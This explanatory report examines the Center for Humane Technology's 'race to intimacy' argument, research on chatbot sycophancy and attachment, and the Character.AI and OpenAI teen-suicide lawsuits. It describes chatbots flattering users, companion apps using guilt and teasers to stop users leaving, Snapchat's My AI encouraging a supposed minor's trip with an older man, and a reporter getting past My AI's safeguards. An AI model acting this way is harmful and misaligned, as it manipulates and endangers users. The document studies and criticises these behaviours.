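# The Center for Humane Technology and the AI "race to intimacy"

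## What is the Center for Humane Technology, and what did "The A.I. Dilemma" argue?

The Center for Humane Technology is a San Francisco nonprofit that campaigns for technology designed around its users' interests. It first became known for criticizing social media. Since 2023 it has also worked on artificial intelligence, starting with a talk called "The A.I. Dilemma". In the talk, co-founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin predicted, among other things, that chatbot companies would enter a "race to intimacy".

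The organisation grew out of a slide deck that Harris made at Google, which he had joined in 2011 when it bought his start-up, Apture. In February 2013 he sent a few colleagues 141 slides titled "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", in which he argued that Google, Apple and Facebook had a responsibility to humanity not to leave people buried in their phones. Tens of thousands of Google employees eventually viewed them. The next year, at a TEDx event in Brussels, he presented the idea under the slogan "Time Well Spent", which he had developed with James Williams and Joe Edelman. It meant that technology should serve what people need and value rather than maximise their time on a device. Harris left Google in December 2015 and founded the Center with Raskin and Randima Fernando in 2018, the year in which Mark Zuckerberg used the same slogan to describe his plans for Facebook.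 The founders reached a much larger audience through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix documentary that 38 million households watched in its first month.

The Center is still small. Siviq, a site that reproduces nonprofits' tax filings, lists revenue of $5.79 million, expenses of $5.81 million and 22 employees for the year to June 2025. Four communications contractors received about $790,000, nearly one dollar in seven of what the Center spent, which fits an organisation whose main product is argument. Its income swings a good deal. The filings on ProPublica's *Center For Humane Technology* page show $2.33 million in the year to June 2022, $9.46 million in the year of the talk and $3.58 million in the year after. (The talk came in the ninth month of that bumper year, so the filings don't reveal how much of the money it brought in.)

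Most of the Center for Humane Technology's income comes from donations, some of them from technology fortunes. Grantable's *Center for Humane Technology*, a funding profile compiled from tax filings for 2020 to 2025, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the largest donor, with $1.9 million. The Omidyar Network Fund, whose money came from eBay, gave $800,000, and the foundation of Craigslist founder Craig Newmark gave $700,000.

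### The attention economy

The Center's argument about AI extends its earlier argument about social media. In an attention economy, companies earn money by holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. Each company therefore tunes its product for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use it, using measures such as time spent, messages sent or return visits. On TikTok, the ranking system uses every swipe to help predict what will keep that person scrolling.

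Competition makes this worse, even if no company intends harm. An app that finds a stronger hook takes users' time from its rivals until they copy it, and then they all look for the next one. Harris calls this the "race to the bottom of the brain stem." Companies target increasingly automatic reactions, such as the craving for approval or the fear of missing something, because a reflex is easier to trigger than a considered choice.

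Harris blames this race for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and the "breakdown of democracy", and he states the causal link as settled. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, objects in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You* that the research is inconclusive and that other causes are involved. Her objection to the list of harms is fair, but companies that earn more when people spend longer on their products still have an incentive to increase that time, whatever its effect on people.

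### The talk of 9 March 2023

Harris and Raskin (2023) gave the talk *The A.I. Dilemma* to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. They had also shown the slides to heads of institutions and large media organisations in New York and Washington, according to the Center's podcast episode of the talk, *The AI Dilemma* (2023). On the day the episode came out, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari published a *New York Times* essay warning, as Fortune (2023) reported, that irresponsible release of AI threatens the "foundations of our society".

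The argument starts from three rules:

1. A new technology creates new responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came on sale, and the jurist Louis Brandeis then had to invent one more or less from scratch.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single one of them can stop it by dropping out.

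The argument depends mostly on the third rule, which is based on very few cases. Harris and Raskin present social media as a failure of coordination and nuclear weapons as a success, and they credit treaties and new international institutions with keeping the bomb to nine countries.

They then call social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, an encounter they believe humanity lost. The systems that rank posts and videos are a simple kind of AI ("curation AI"). Generative models, which produce text, images and sound, are the "second contact" ("creation AI"). Raskin traces the change to the transformer, a model design from 2017 that treats almost anything as a language. A picture becomes a row of patches, speech becomes a row of small sounds, and the model learns to predict the missing piece. Fields that once had separate textbooks could now share every advance. The speakers list dangers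 including cloned voices, automated hacking and the "race to intimacy", and use an imagined persuasion system called AlphaPersuade and a test of Snapchat's chatbot as illustrations.

"The A.I. Dilemma" argued that regulation was urgent because of what it called entanglement. Once teenagers need an account to have a social life, journalists need one to reach readers and campaigns need one to win votes, removing or even regulating the product hurts everybody who has come to depend on it. Rules do little harm before that point and a great deal after it. The time available to act was also shrinking. By the talk's figures, Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half years, and ChatGPT two months. This part of the talk seems the most familiar to critics of AI, and it depends least on disputed facts about what models can do.

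Harris and Raskin want companies to slow the public deployment of large language models while research continues, and to show that a product is safe before release, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. They also pass on suggestions that developers should know who their customers are before handing over a model, and should pay for any damage it does, even if it leaked. They cite a recent case in which Facebook released a model to researchers who filled out a perfunctory form, and someone posted it on the message board 4chan within days. They answer the objection that a slowdown would give China the lead by arguing that Chinese developers were following American ones closely, partly by using openly released models, so fewer public releases would slow both countries.

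The speakers' third rule implies that a company cannot slow down alone, so slower deployment needs an agreement among rivals, and they say they don't know how to get one. Liability takes up only a few sentences of the talk, but it fits the diagnosis best of all the proposals, because a court can impose it on one company at a time without anyone's consent and it raises the cost of a reckless release. Harris was still making the same diagnosis in an interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in April 2026, describing a "race to the bottom" that outpaces people's ability to govern the results.

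### Four claims at their sources

Harris opened by saying that half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance of extinction, and asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of going down. The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at either of two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. It asked a random subset of them for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. Weiss-Blatt found 162 answers to that question in the raw data, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that just 81 of them were 10% or higher.

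Weiss-Blatt goes too far in calling the claim false. A random subset can represent the whole group, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues, and other questions gave similar results. In the same 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from advanced AI, with extinction as the example. In the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording.

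Harris, however, left out "disempowerment", which is much broader than extinction. He also used the question about loss of control, which had a higher median answer than the general question. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route, the median was 5%. The two answers are inconsistent, since loss of control is only one of those routes. AI Impacts suggests the cause may be noise, or the common tendency to judge a specific scenario likelier than a general one. Either way, the answers are rough guesses, not based on testing as an aircraft engineer's estimate would be, and AI Impacts does not present them as reliable forecasts.

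People also disagree about who counts as an AI researcher. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that even the enlarged 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. A University College London poll of 4,260 researchers found much more optimism. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% saw more benefits than risks, and 9% saw the reverse. Those results are compatible with the extinction figures, since a person can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

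Harris's use of the number is odd. The statistic concerns the risk of losing control of AI, but early in the talk he and Raskin say that they have not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", the scenario in which a self-improving AI escapes human control. Harris instead uses the statistic to support an argument about scams, elections and chatbots, which the researchers had not been asked to judge.

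**Models had the theory of mind of a nine-year-old.** Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes. The claim comes from a paper by the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski, *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (2023). Kosinski gave models the false-belief stories that psychologists use with children. In one, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character reads the label but cannot see inside. The model has to work out that she thinks the bag contains chocolate. The best model of November 2022 solved about as many of these stories as nine-year-olds do.

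Within weeks Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied with *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). Ullman made the bag transparent so that the character could see the popcorn, but the model still answered that she expected chocolate. In 2024 Kosinski published a stricter version of the study, with control stories that a model also had to get right. The November 2022 model solved 20% of the tasks, and GPT-4 solved 75%, about the level of a six-year-old. The stricter study confirmed the trend but showed that the age was wrong. Harris and Raskin also spoke of a nine-year-old's "strategy level", which these tests don't measure.

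**2024 would be "the last human election".** They meant that afterwards the side with more computing power would win, through mass-produced messages and bots that build relationships with voters over years. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2024) found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the American presidential result, though mainly because data on how voters react was lacking. These findings count against the idea that voters were about to lose control of elections. They can't refute the prediction, which taken literally is about elections after 2024, and the next presidential one is in 2028.

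**AI beats tests as fast as people can make them.** This claim has held up best. Raskin's evidence was a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters expected AI to reach 52% on competition mathematics in four years, but it passed 50% in less than one. A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

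### Criti-hype and the prodigal techbro

Some critics think the Center flatters the industry it attacks. Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, uses the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its own power but presents that power as a threat. Vice said, in an episode on Vinsel's essay, that people talk this way when they have something to sell. In *The Social Dilemma*, Harris said that designers' decisions would cause two billion people to have thoughts they "didn't intend to have." That claim would help companies sell advertising if people believed it, but Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* relays Vinsel's reply that Harris gave no evidence that designers have this power.

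The charge of criti-hype fits the talk's claims about AI's power over minds. Raskin said that AlphaPersuade was "completely possible with today's technology" and would out-persuade any known human, but he cited no experiment. The charge also fits the talk's comparison of AI's theory of mind to a nine-year-old's. It is a poor guide to the speed of progress, where the companies' boasts and the Center's alarm both proved more accurate than a sceptic in 2023 would have guessed.

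In "The Prodigal Techbro", an essay in The Conversationalist (2020), Maria Farrell objects to who gets heard on the harms of technology. The essay describes technology executives, Harris among them, who discover that their old employers do harm and return as experts on taming them, with book deals and TED talks. People who saw the problem from the start get less money and attention, and Farrell names several, including Nighat Dad of the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan and Gus Hosein of Privacy International. Farrell sees a moral hazard in rewarding people who do the right thing late over those who did it early. Farrell also thinks policy suffers, because the repentant insiders want to restore the founders' good intentions and leave the structure of the industry alone.

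The Center published *AI Myths and Misconceptions* (2023), a set of answers to its critics, two months after the talk. *AI Myths and Misconceptions* addresses five objections, such as that AI is "just a tool" or that America must not slow down, but not Vinsel's or Farrell's. Parts of it can still serve as a reply to them. Against the charge of hype, the Center points to a checkable fact: users could already give GPT-4 a goal and let it plan and act in a loop, which no conventional tool does. The Center also places the greatest risk in ordinary use of AI under "late stage capitalism" rather than in bad actors, which suggests that it does not want the structure left alone.

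The Center's account of how the talk came about is the nearest thing to a defence on the question of who gets heard. People inside the AI companies brought the Center their worries, and it turned them into a story that outsiders could follow. Former insiders are probably better placed to do that, which is a reason to listen to Harris. Farrell never disputed that he was worth listening to, but complained that Dad and Hosein had been right for longer and had a fraction of his audience.

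## How is a race for attention supposed to become a race to intimacy, and does the evidence show it?

Harris and Raskin gave the "race to intimacy" only a few sentences in "The A.I. Dilemma". Social media companies had competed for attention, and Harris and Raskin expected chatbot companies to compete for something narrower, the user's closest relationship. Whichever chatbot holds the "primary intimate relationship in your life, wins". That position is harder to share than attention, because a person can split an evening among five apps but is unlikely to have five closest confidants. Harris's example was Replika, which already sold chatbots as friends, and he stressed that nothing it did was illegal.

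Raskin thought companies would win that place in people's lives with a system like AlphaPersuade, a thought experiment based on AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. In AlphaPersuade, two language models each receive a secret topic, and each tries to get the other to say positive things about it. To win, a model must work out its opponent's goals and how to persuade it, and it would get better at this over millions of rounds. Raskin also imagined a romantic version, AlphaFlirt. Self-play works for Go because the rules determine who wins, but in AlphaPersuade the judge is another model, and a trick that works on models might not work on people. Companies also have a more direct way to learn what works on people, since millions of people already use and rate chatbots.

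The talk's evidence from a real product was Raskin's test of My AI, a chatbot Snapchat had just pinned to the top of users' friend lists. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old girl who had met a man 18 years older and was about to leave the state with him for her birthday. In the exchange he showed, My AI's replies were congratulatory and included advice on making the trip special, but no warning that the man might be grooming her. The Washington Post also got past My AI's safeguards, in a separate test described in Fast Company Middle East's *Snapchat's AI could be the creepiest chatbot yet*.

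This was a serious failure, but it's odd evidence for a race to intimacy. My AI missed an obvious danger, which is different from trying to become the girl's closest friend. The test does illustrate a hasty release, which is largely how Harris used it. "This isn't about one bad tech company," Harris (2023) wrote on Twitter, blaming the AI race. In the talk, he said that Snapchat had added the chatbot because it feared losing to companies that would add one.

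### From approval to attachment

The full argument begins with companies competing for use, which leads them to train their models on what users approve of. Users tend to approve of agreement and praise, so the training rewards sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. Human-like design, such as a persona, claimed feelings or remembered details, then leads users to treat the chatbot as a person and grow attached to it. Attached users come back and confide more, which gives the company revenue and data.

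The clearest example comes from the training step. Developers adjust a finished model using people's ratings of its replies, to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy. Users who tried the update before release had liked it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that something was off.

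That is close to what the argument predicts, at least for training. But there was also pressure against flattery, since public ridicule made it a liability within days.

Ratings could mislead a company even without such a mistake, according to *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, ranging from a cold, formal one to one that shared "feelings" and claimed to have lived through things. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

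After the first conversation, participants rated the friend-like versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth conversation, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants never found the friend-like versions more helpful. A company that trains its chatbot on users' first impressions will therefore make it friendlier than they will want a month later.

The evidence that memory increases attachment is weaker. Kirk and colleagues also randomised whether the model could see earlier conversations. This mostly made no difference to attachment, although it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend. One possible reason is that a warm chatbot seems to remember people even when it can't. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with friend-like versions rated it 13 points more personalised.

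People confided in the chatbots whether or not the chatbots acted like friends. Participants rated their comfort with sharing personal information at 68 out of 100 on average, and friend-like versions raised that rating by only about 2.5 points.

### What attachment is worth

How much a company gains from attachment depends on how it charges. Suppose that each reply costs a company 0.1 cents to generate. One chatbot earns 0.2 cents per message from advertising, and another charges $10 a month. (All of these figures are invented.)

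| Monthly profit per user | 300 messages | 3,000 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | $0.30 | $3.00 |
| Flat subscription | $9.70 | $7.00 |

With advertising, ten times the messages bring ten times the profit, so the company wants people to keep talking. Under a flat fee, a heavy user costs the company $2.70 more than a light user, and profit depends mainly on how long people keep paying. A light user who cancels after four months is worth $38.80, while one who stays for two years is worth $232.80.

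An affectionate chatbot could keep someone subscribed for two years, as could one that is good at spreadsheets. A flat fee therefore leaves companies a reason to encourage attachment, but removes the reason to maximise the time people spend with the chatbot. In that respect, the "race to intimacy" is a better prediction for subscription products than a simple repeat of the attention economy.

Most companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, have more complicated finances than this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked at six of the most downloaded and found that three carried advertising and five sold premium extras. Selling extras can bring back the incentive to keep people talking, even for a company that also charges a subscription.

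### Addictive intelligence

Other critics share much of the Center's worry but blame different things. In *Echo Chambers of One*, an episode of the Center's podcast, executive director Daniel Barcay described a race for "our affection and even our intimacy". His guests were Pattie Maes and Pat Pataranutaporn, MIT researchers who study how people interact with AI. Pataranutaporn, who co-wrote an article on "addictive intelligence" for MIT Technology Review, worries that a chatbot can adapt to each person and tell them what they want to hear, until they depend on it. He said the article was hypothetical when he wrote it, and that he was shocked to learn a few months later of the suicide of Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager who had become attached to a chatbot. Maes fears "bubbles of one", in which a person and a flattering chatbot drift into a view of the world that nobody else shares.

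Maes is more hopeful than the Center about design. She thinks AI itself can be neutral, and that a chatbot could coach people through trouble with friends and family. She wants benchmarks that measure whether a model draws people towards human company or away from it. Pataranutaporn disagreed that AI can be neutral, arguing that there is always someone with intentions behind the technology.

Barcay then asked how healthier chatbots could beat addictive ones in a competitive market. Pataranutaporn replied that this may be asking too much of technology, and that society also needs regulation and civic education. The reply is fair but doesn't answer the question, which is the hardest one for anyone who hopes better design will be enough.

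The MIT sociologist Sherry Turkle raises a different objection. At a panel that Barcay hosted, she repeatedly said that a chatbot has no inner life, however much it seems to have one. That objection doesn't depend on a race, so it would apply equally to a chatbot run by a charity.

### Do companies design for attachment?

The most direct evidence is how chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. De Freitas and colleagues had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 with each of six companion chatbots. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two people classified the chatbot's reply. The paper's abstract misleadingly calls these "real farewells". Across five of the products, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, some tempted the user with a secret or a selfie, and some described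 physically holding the user back. The sixth product, a wellness chatbot called Flourish, gave no manipulative replies.

They then tested whether such replies keep people chatting, in an experiment where 1,161 American adults talked with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. After a polite farewell, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot wrote that it wanted to say one more thing first, they sent 3.6 and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger, not enjoyment, explained the extra messages. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

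These results show that the products behave manipulatively, but not that anyone planned it. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction may produce clingy farewells without being instructed to, and users write many of Character.AI's characters themselves. Replika is the better test because the company offers a single companion of its own, and 31% of that companion's replies were manipulative. Even if no one at Replika intended this, the company could have found it with an afternoon of testing.

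General-purpose chatbots are moving in the same direction. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for friend-like behaviour on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model scored a little over halfway between neutral and the setting that produced the most attachment in their trial. The friendliest setting produced less attachment, apparently because it put people off, so companies have a commercial reason to stop short of it.

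### Does attachment harm users?

Estimates of how many people are affected vary widely. Barcay wrote that companionship had become the top use of generative AI, but usage records suggest that emotional use is less widespread. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and MIT, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, such as pet names or requests for emotional support. They focused on about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, where they expected to find the most emotion. Even in this group, most people showed most of the signs rarely or never. Emotional use was concentrated in the top tenth of users, and for a few people it appeared in more than half of their conversations.

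Survey answers suggest wider use. A third of the British adults in Kirk's trial had used AI for company or emotional support in the past year, though only 4% did so daily. Most of them had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible if many people do this occasionally and a few do it very often. Barcay's claim is hard to reconcile with either finding.

The same trial offers the best causal evidence on harm, and its results are mixed. Compared with the cold versions, friend-like ones made people about 6 points sadder (out of 100) when conversations ended and about 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues compare to early dependence. They estimate one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people given a friend-like version, or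 every 11 if the conversations were also about personal matters. Yet after a month, the friend-like versions had no measurable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being, so the average adult showed neither the damage that critics fear nor the comfort that companies advertise.

OpenAI and MIT also ran a trial, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. Those who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot.

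The expressive voice led people to use the chatbot for longer than text did, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4. At equal amounts of use, though, people with the expressive voice were less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. That seems to count against the Center, but if longer use does harm, a comparison at equal use hides that part of the voice's effect. Participants also averaged barely five minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

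*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Nature Human Behaviour in 2026, reports a survey of 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chats. Only 12% gave companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner". People who mainly sought companionship reported lower well-being than other users, and the gap was about as large as the one between single people and those in relationships. Heavier use in general went with higher well-being, so time spent is a poor guide to harm.

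The gap was wider among people who confided more in the chatbot. This held when the researchers grouped people by stated purpose, but not when they grouped them by how they described the chatbot. The researchers also surveyed people only once, and people with fewer friends were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot in the first place. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore claims more than the data support, even with its "may". Cause could run both ways, and PsyPost describes a study that followed people over time and found initial signs that loneliness leads people to chatbots and that using them for company then makes them lonelier.

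Some evidence points to a benefit. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, using YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to the chatbot, roughly as much as among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and doing nothing made people lonelier. In a further experiment, the relief recurred over a week of daily use.

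The groups were small, and the researchers excluded about half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusingly worded check. Still, the finding is plausible, and it doesn't contradict the others, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without making someone less lonely a month later. In 18 interviews for *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, a 2026 study, people also reported mixed effects, describing both emotional support and a risk of withdrawing from other people.

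### Is competition the cause?

Harris and Raskin care most about this part of the argument, but it has the least evidence, and none of these studies tests it. At most, they show that companies have an incentive to encourage attachment. A company without rivals would have that incentive too. For example, a monopoly funded by advertising would still earn more from people who couldn't stop talking to its chatbot.

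Competition might make things worse by putting any company that holds back at a disadvantage, but it might also help if users leave manipulative products for better ones. De Freitas and colleagues found some support for the second possibility in a final experiment, in which manipulative farewells made people more inclined to quit the product and criticise it to others.

Comparisons between the products are inconclusive. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which had the highest rates of manipulative farewells, both carried advertising, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five products that used them. Flourish, which used none, is a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. This suggests that a company's purpose matters, but Flourish is a single product with a different function from the others. The rise in friend-like behaviour across 100 models fits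 a race, but it would look the same if every developer had adopted similar training methods.

Better evidence would show companies changing their chatbots in response to a rival, for example a memo proposing a warmer persona because a competitor's users were staying longer. Outsiders rarely see such evidence, or even ordinary conversations with chatbots. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a Carnegie Mellon University team has turned to court documents to learn how attachments to chatbots develop. Lawsuits may also be the best hope for evidence about companies' motives, because a court can order a company to hand over its internal records.

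## What did the Center do in the chatbot lawsuits, and what have they settled?

The Center advised the families' lawyers as an expert consultant in two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*. An expert consultant usually helps lawyers prepare, whereas an expert witness testifies and faces questions from the other side. The Center did not bring either case or represent anyone in court.

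Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Her lawyers were from the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which both use product law against technology companies. The Center's *Litigation Case Study* on Character.AI dates the suit to November, perhaps because of an amended complaint from that month. Garcia (2025) cited the amended complaint in her Senate testimony.

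The Center taught Garcia's lawyers how Character.AI worked and researched its design. It also studied similar chatbots to show that Sewell's experience was not isolated. It publicly argued that the "race to AGI", the contest to build AI that matches people at most tasks, had led Character.AI to release a dangerous product. By June 2025, it had counted more than 150 news reports on the case. It took its analysis to policymakers, including the European Commission and a conference of state attorneys general.

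The Center had a shorter role in the second case. Matthew and Maria Raine, represented by the law firm Edelson, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI, the Center advised the lawyers on the technology for the launch of the case and helped with the publicity, which stressed sycophancy, memory, human-like design and the race for market dominance. The Center continues to use the Raines' story in its campaign for new laws.

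The Center was therefore advising one side while commenting publicly on the cases and citing them to legislators. Advocacy groups often do this, and the Center is open about it. But the Center is an interested party, and at least one of its accounts of the evidence and rulings is wrong.

### Garcia's claims and Character.AI's defence

*Order* (2025), by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations. Sewell began using Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within months he had become withdrawn and left his school basketball team. He paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and thought social media was the cause. Sewell died in February 2024.

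Garcia's main claims relied on product liability, the law that makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product. Her lawyers alleged a design defect, which is a flaw in the product's design rather than a mistake in making one copy of it. They said the flaw was the app's human-like design. Characters stuttered, showed typing dots, and often insisted that they were real people. Until August 2024, app stores rated the app suitable for 12-year-olds.

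Focusing on design also helped legally, because American law strongly protects speech. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, a paper from the Washington think tank AEI, the company said courts had consistently thrown out suits that blamed media and technology companies for harmful speech, even where a minor had died by suicide. The paper found "a mountain of case-law precedent" for this argument. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive what the characters wrote, and it denied that its app was a product.

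Google's role fits the Center's view of competition better than Sewell's conversations do. According to the complaint, Shazeer and De Freitas wanted to release a chatbot called LaMDA while they worked at Google in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, so they left and started Character.AI. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion to license the start-up's model, and hired both men back. If that account is right, one company's restraint did not keep the technology off the market, which is what Harris and Raskin's third rule predicts. This is evidence of a race to release chatbots, but it is little evidence of a race to make them intimate.

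### What the judge decided in May 2025

On 21 May 2025 Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss, a defendant's request to end a case early, and let most of the case continue. In ruling on such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's alleged facts are true and asks only whether they make a plausible legal claim. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reported that Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but kept others, including wrongful death and deceptive trade practices.

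**Speech.** Conway agreed with Character.AI that it could defend its users' First Amendment rights, much as a beer seller had once been allowed to defend the rights of young men who could not legally buy its beer. But the company still had to show that a language model's output is speech. It compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but did not explain how the two were alike in relevant ways. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open.

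Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. So a missing age check could be a product defect, but a character's opinion about death could not. This was the plaintiffs' most useful win because it let them pursue product liability claims, though she did not find that the app was defective.

The founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Garcia answered that they and their company were effectively the same, which could justify "piercing the corporate veil", or looking past the company to its owners. Conway thought the complaint's allegations could conceivably support that argument. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and allowed the founders to renew their motion after 90 days.

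Conway postponed the decision on whether to pierce the corporate veil, so the Center's case study is wrong to say that the ruling "pierced" it. The Center was more accurate on the day of the ruling, when it said in a joint statement with Garcia's lawyers that AI systems can count as products.

Others overstated the ruling more. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a Tech Justice Law page by some of Garcia's lawyers, says Conway concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (2025), from the legal news service Mealey's, reported that the output is not protected speech and that Google's involvement makes it liable. Conway held only that Garcia had alleged enough against Google for her claims against it to continue. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law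 professor Eric Goldman points out that Conway could not yet consider any evidence of what Google did to fix the problems its staff raised in 2021.

Free-speech groups thought Conway had decided too little. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory". The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, two digital rights groups, supported an immediate appeal in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). The groups' complaint has some merit, because a constitutional right not to face a trial loses much of its value if a company only finds out after the trial that it had the right. But Character.AI argued by analogy, and it could have given Conway a better argument.

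### The ban and the settlement

In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. Garcia said the change came "too late", according to an NBC headline on Tech Justice Law's page. The lawsuits were one of several pressures on the company. The Texas attorney general was investigating Character.AI, and in September the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven technology companies to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on children. Still, the ban is some evidence that legal pressure can change one company's product without an agreement among its rivals.

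Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families on undisclosed terms. The settlement ended the chance of an appeal that might have resolved the speech question. It also prevented a trial, where the families' lawyers could have shown a jury internal records about why Character.AI designed its characters as it did.

### The ChatGPT cases

The Raines' lawsuit applies the same theory to a general-purpose chatbot. Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and over several months came to confide in it. The complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, says ChatGPT became his "confidant and therapist". The family alleges that it discouraged him from talking to his parents and kept the conversation going even as OpenAI's systems flagged more and more of his messages for self-harm. They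 also allege that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations like Adam's.

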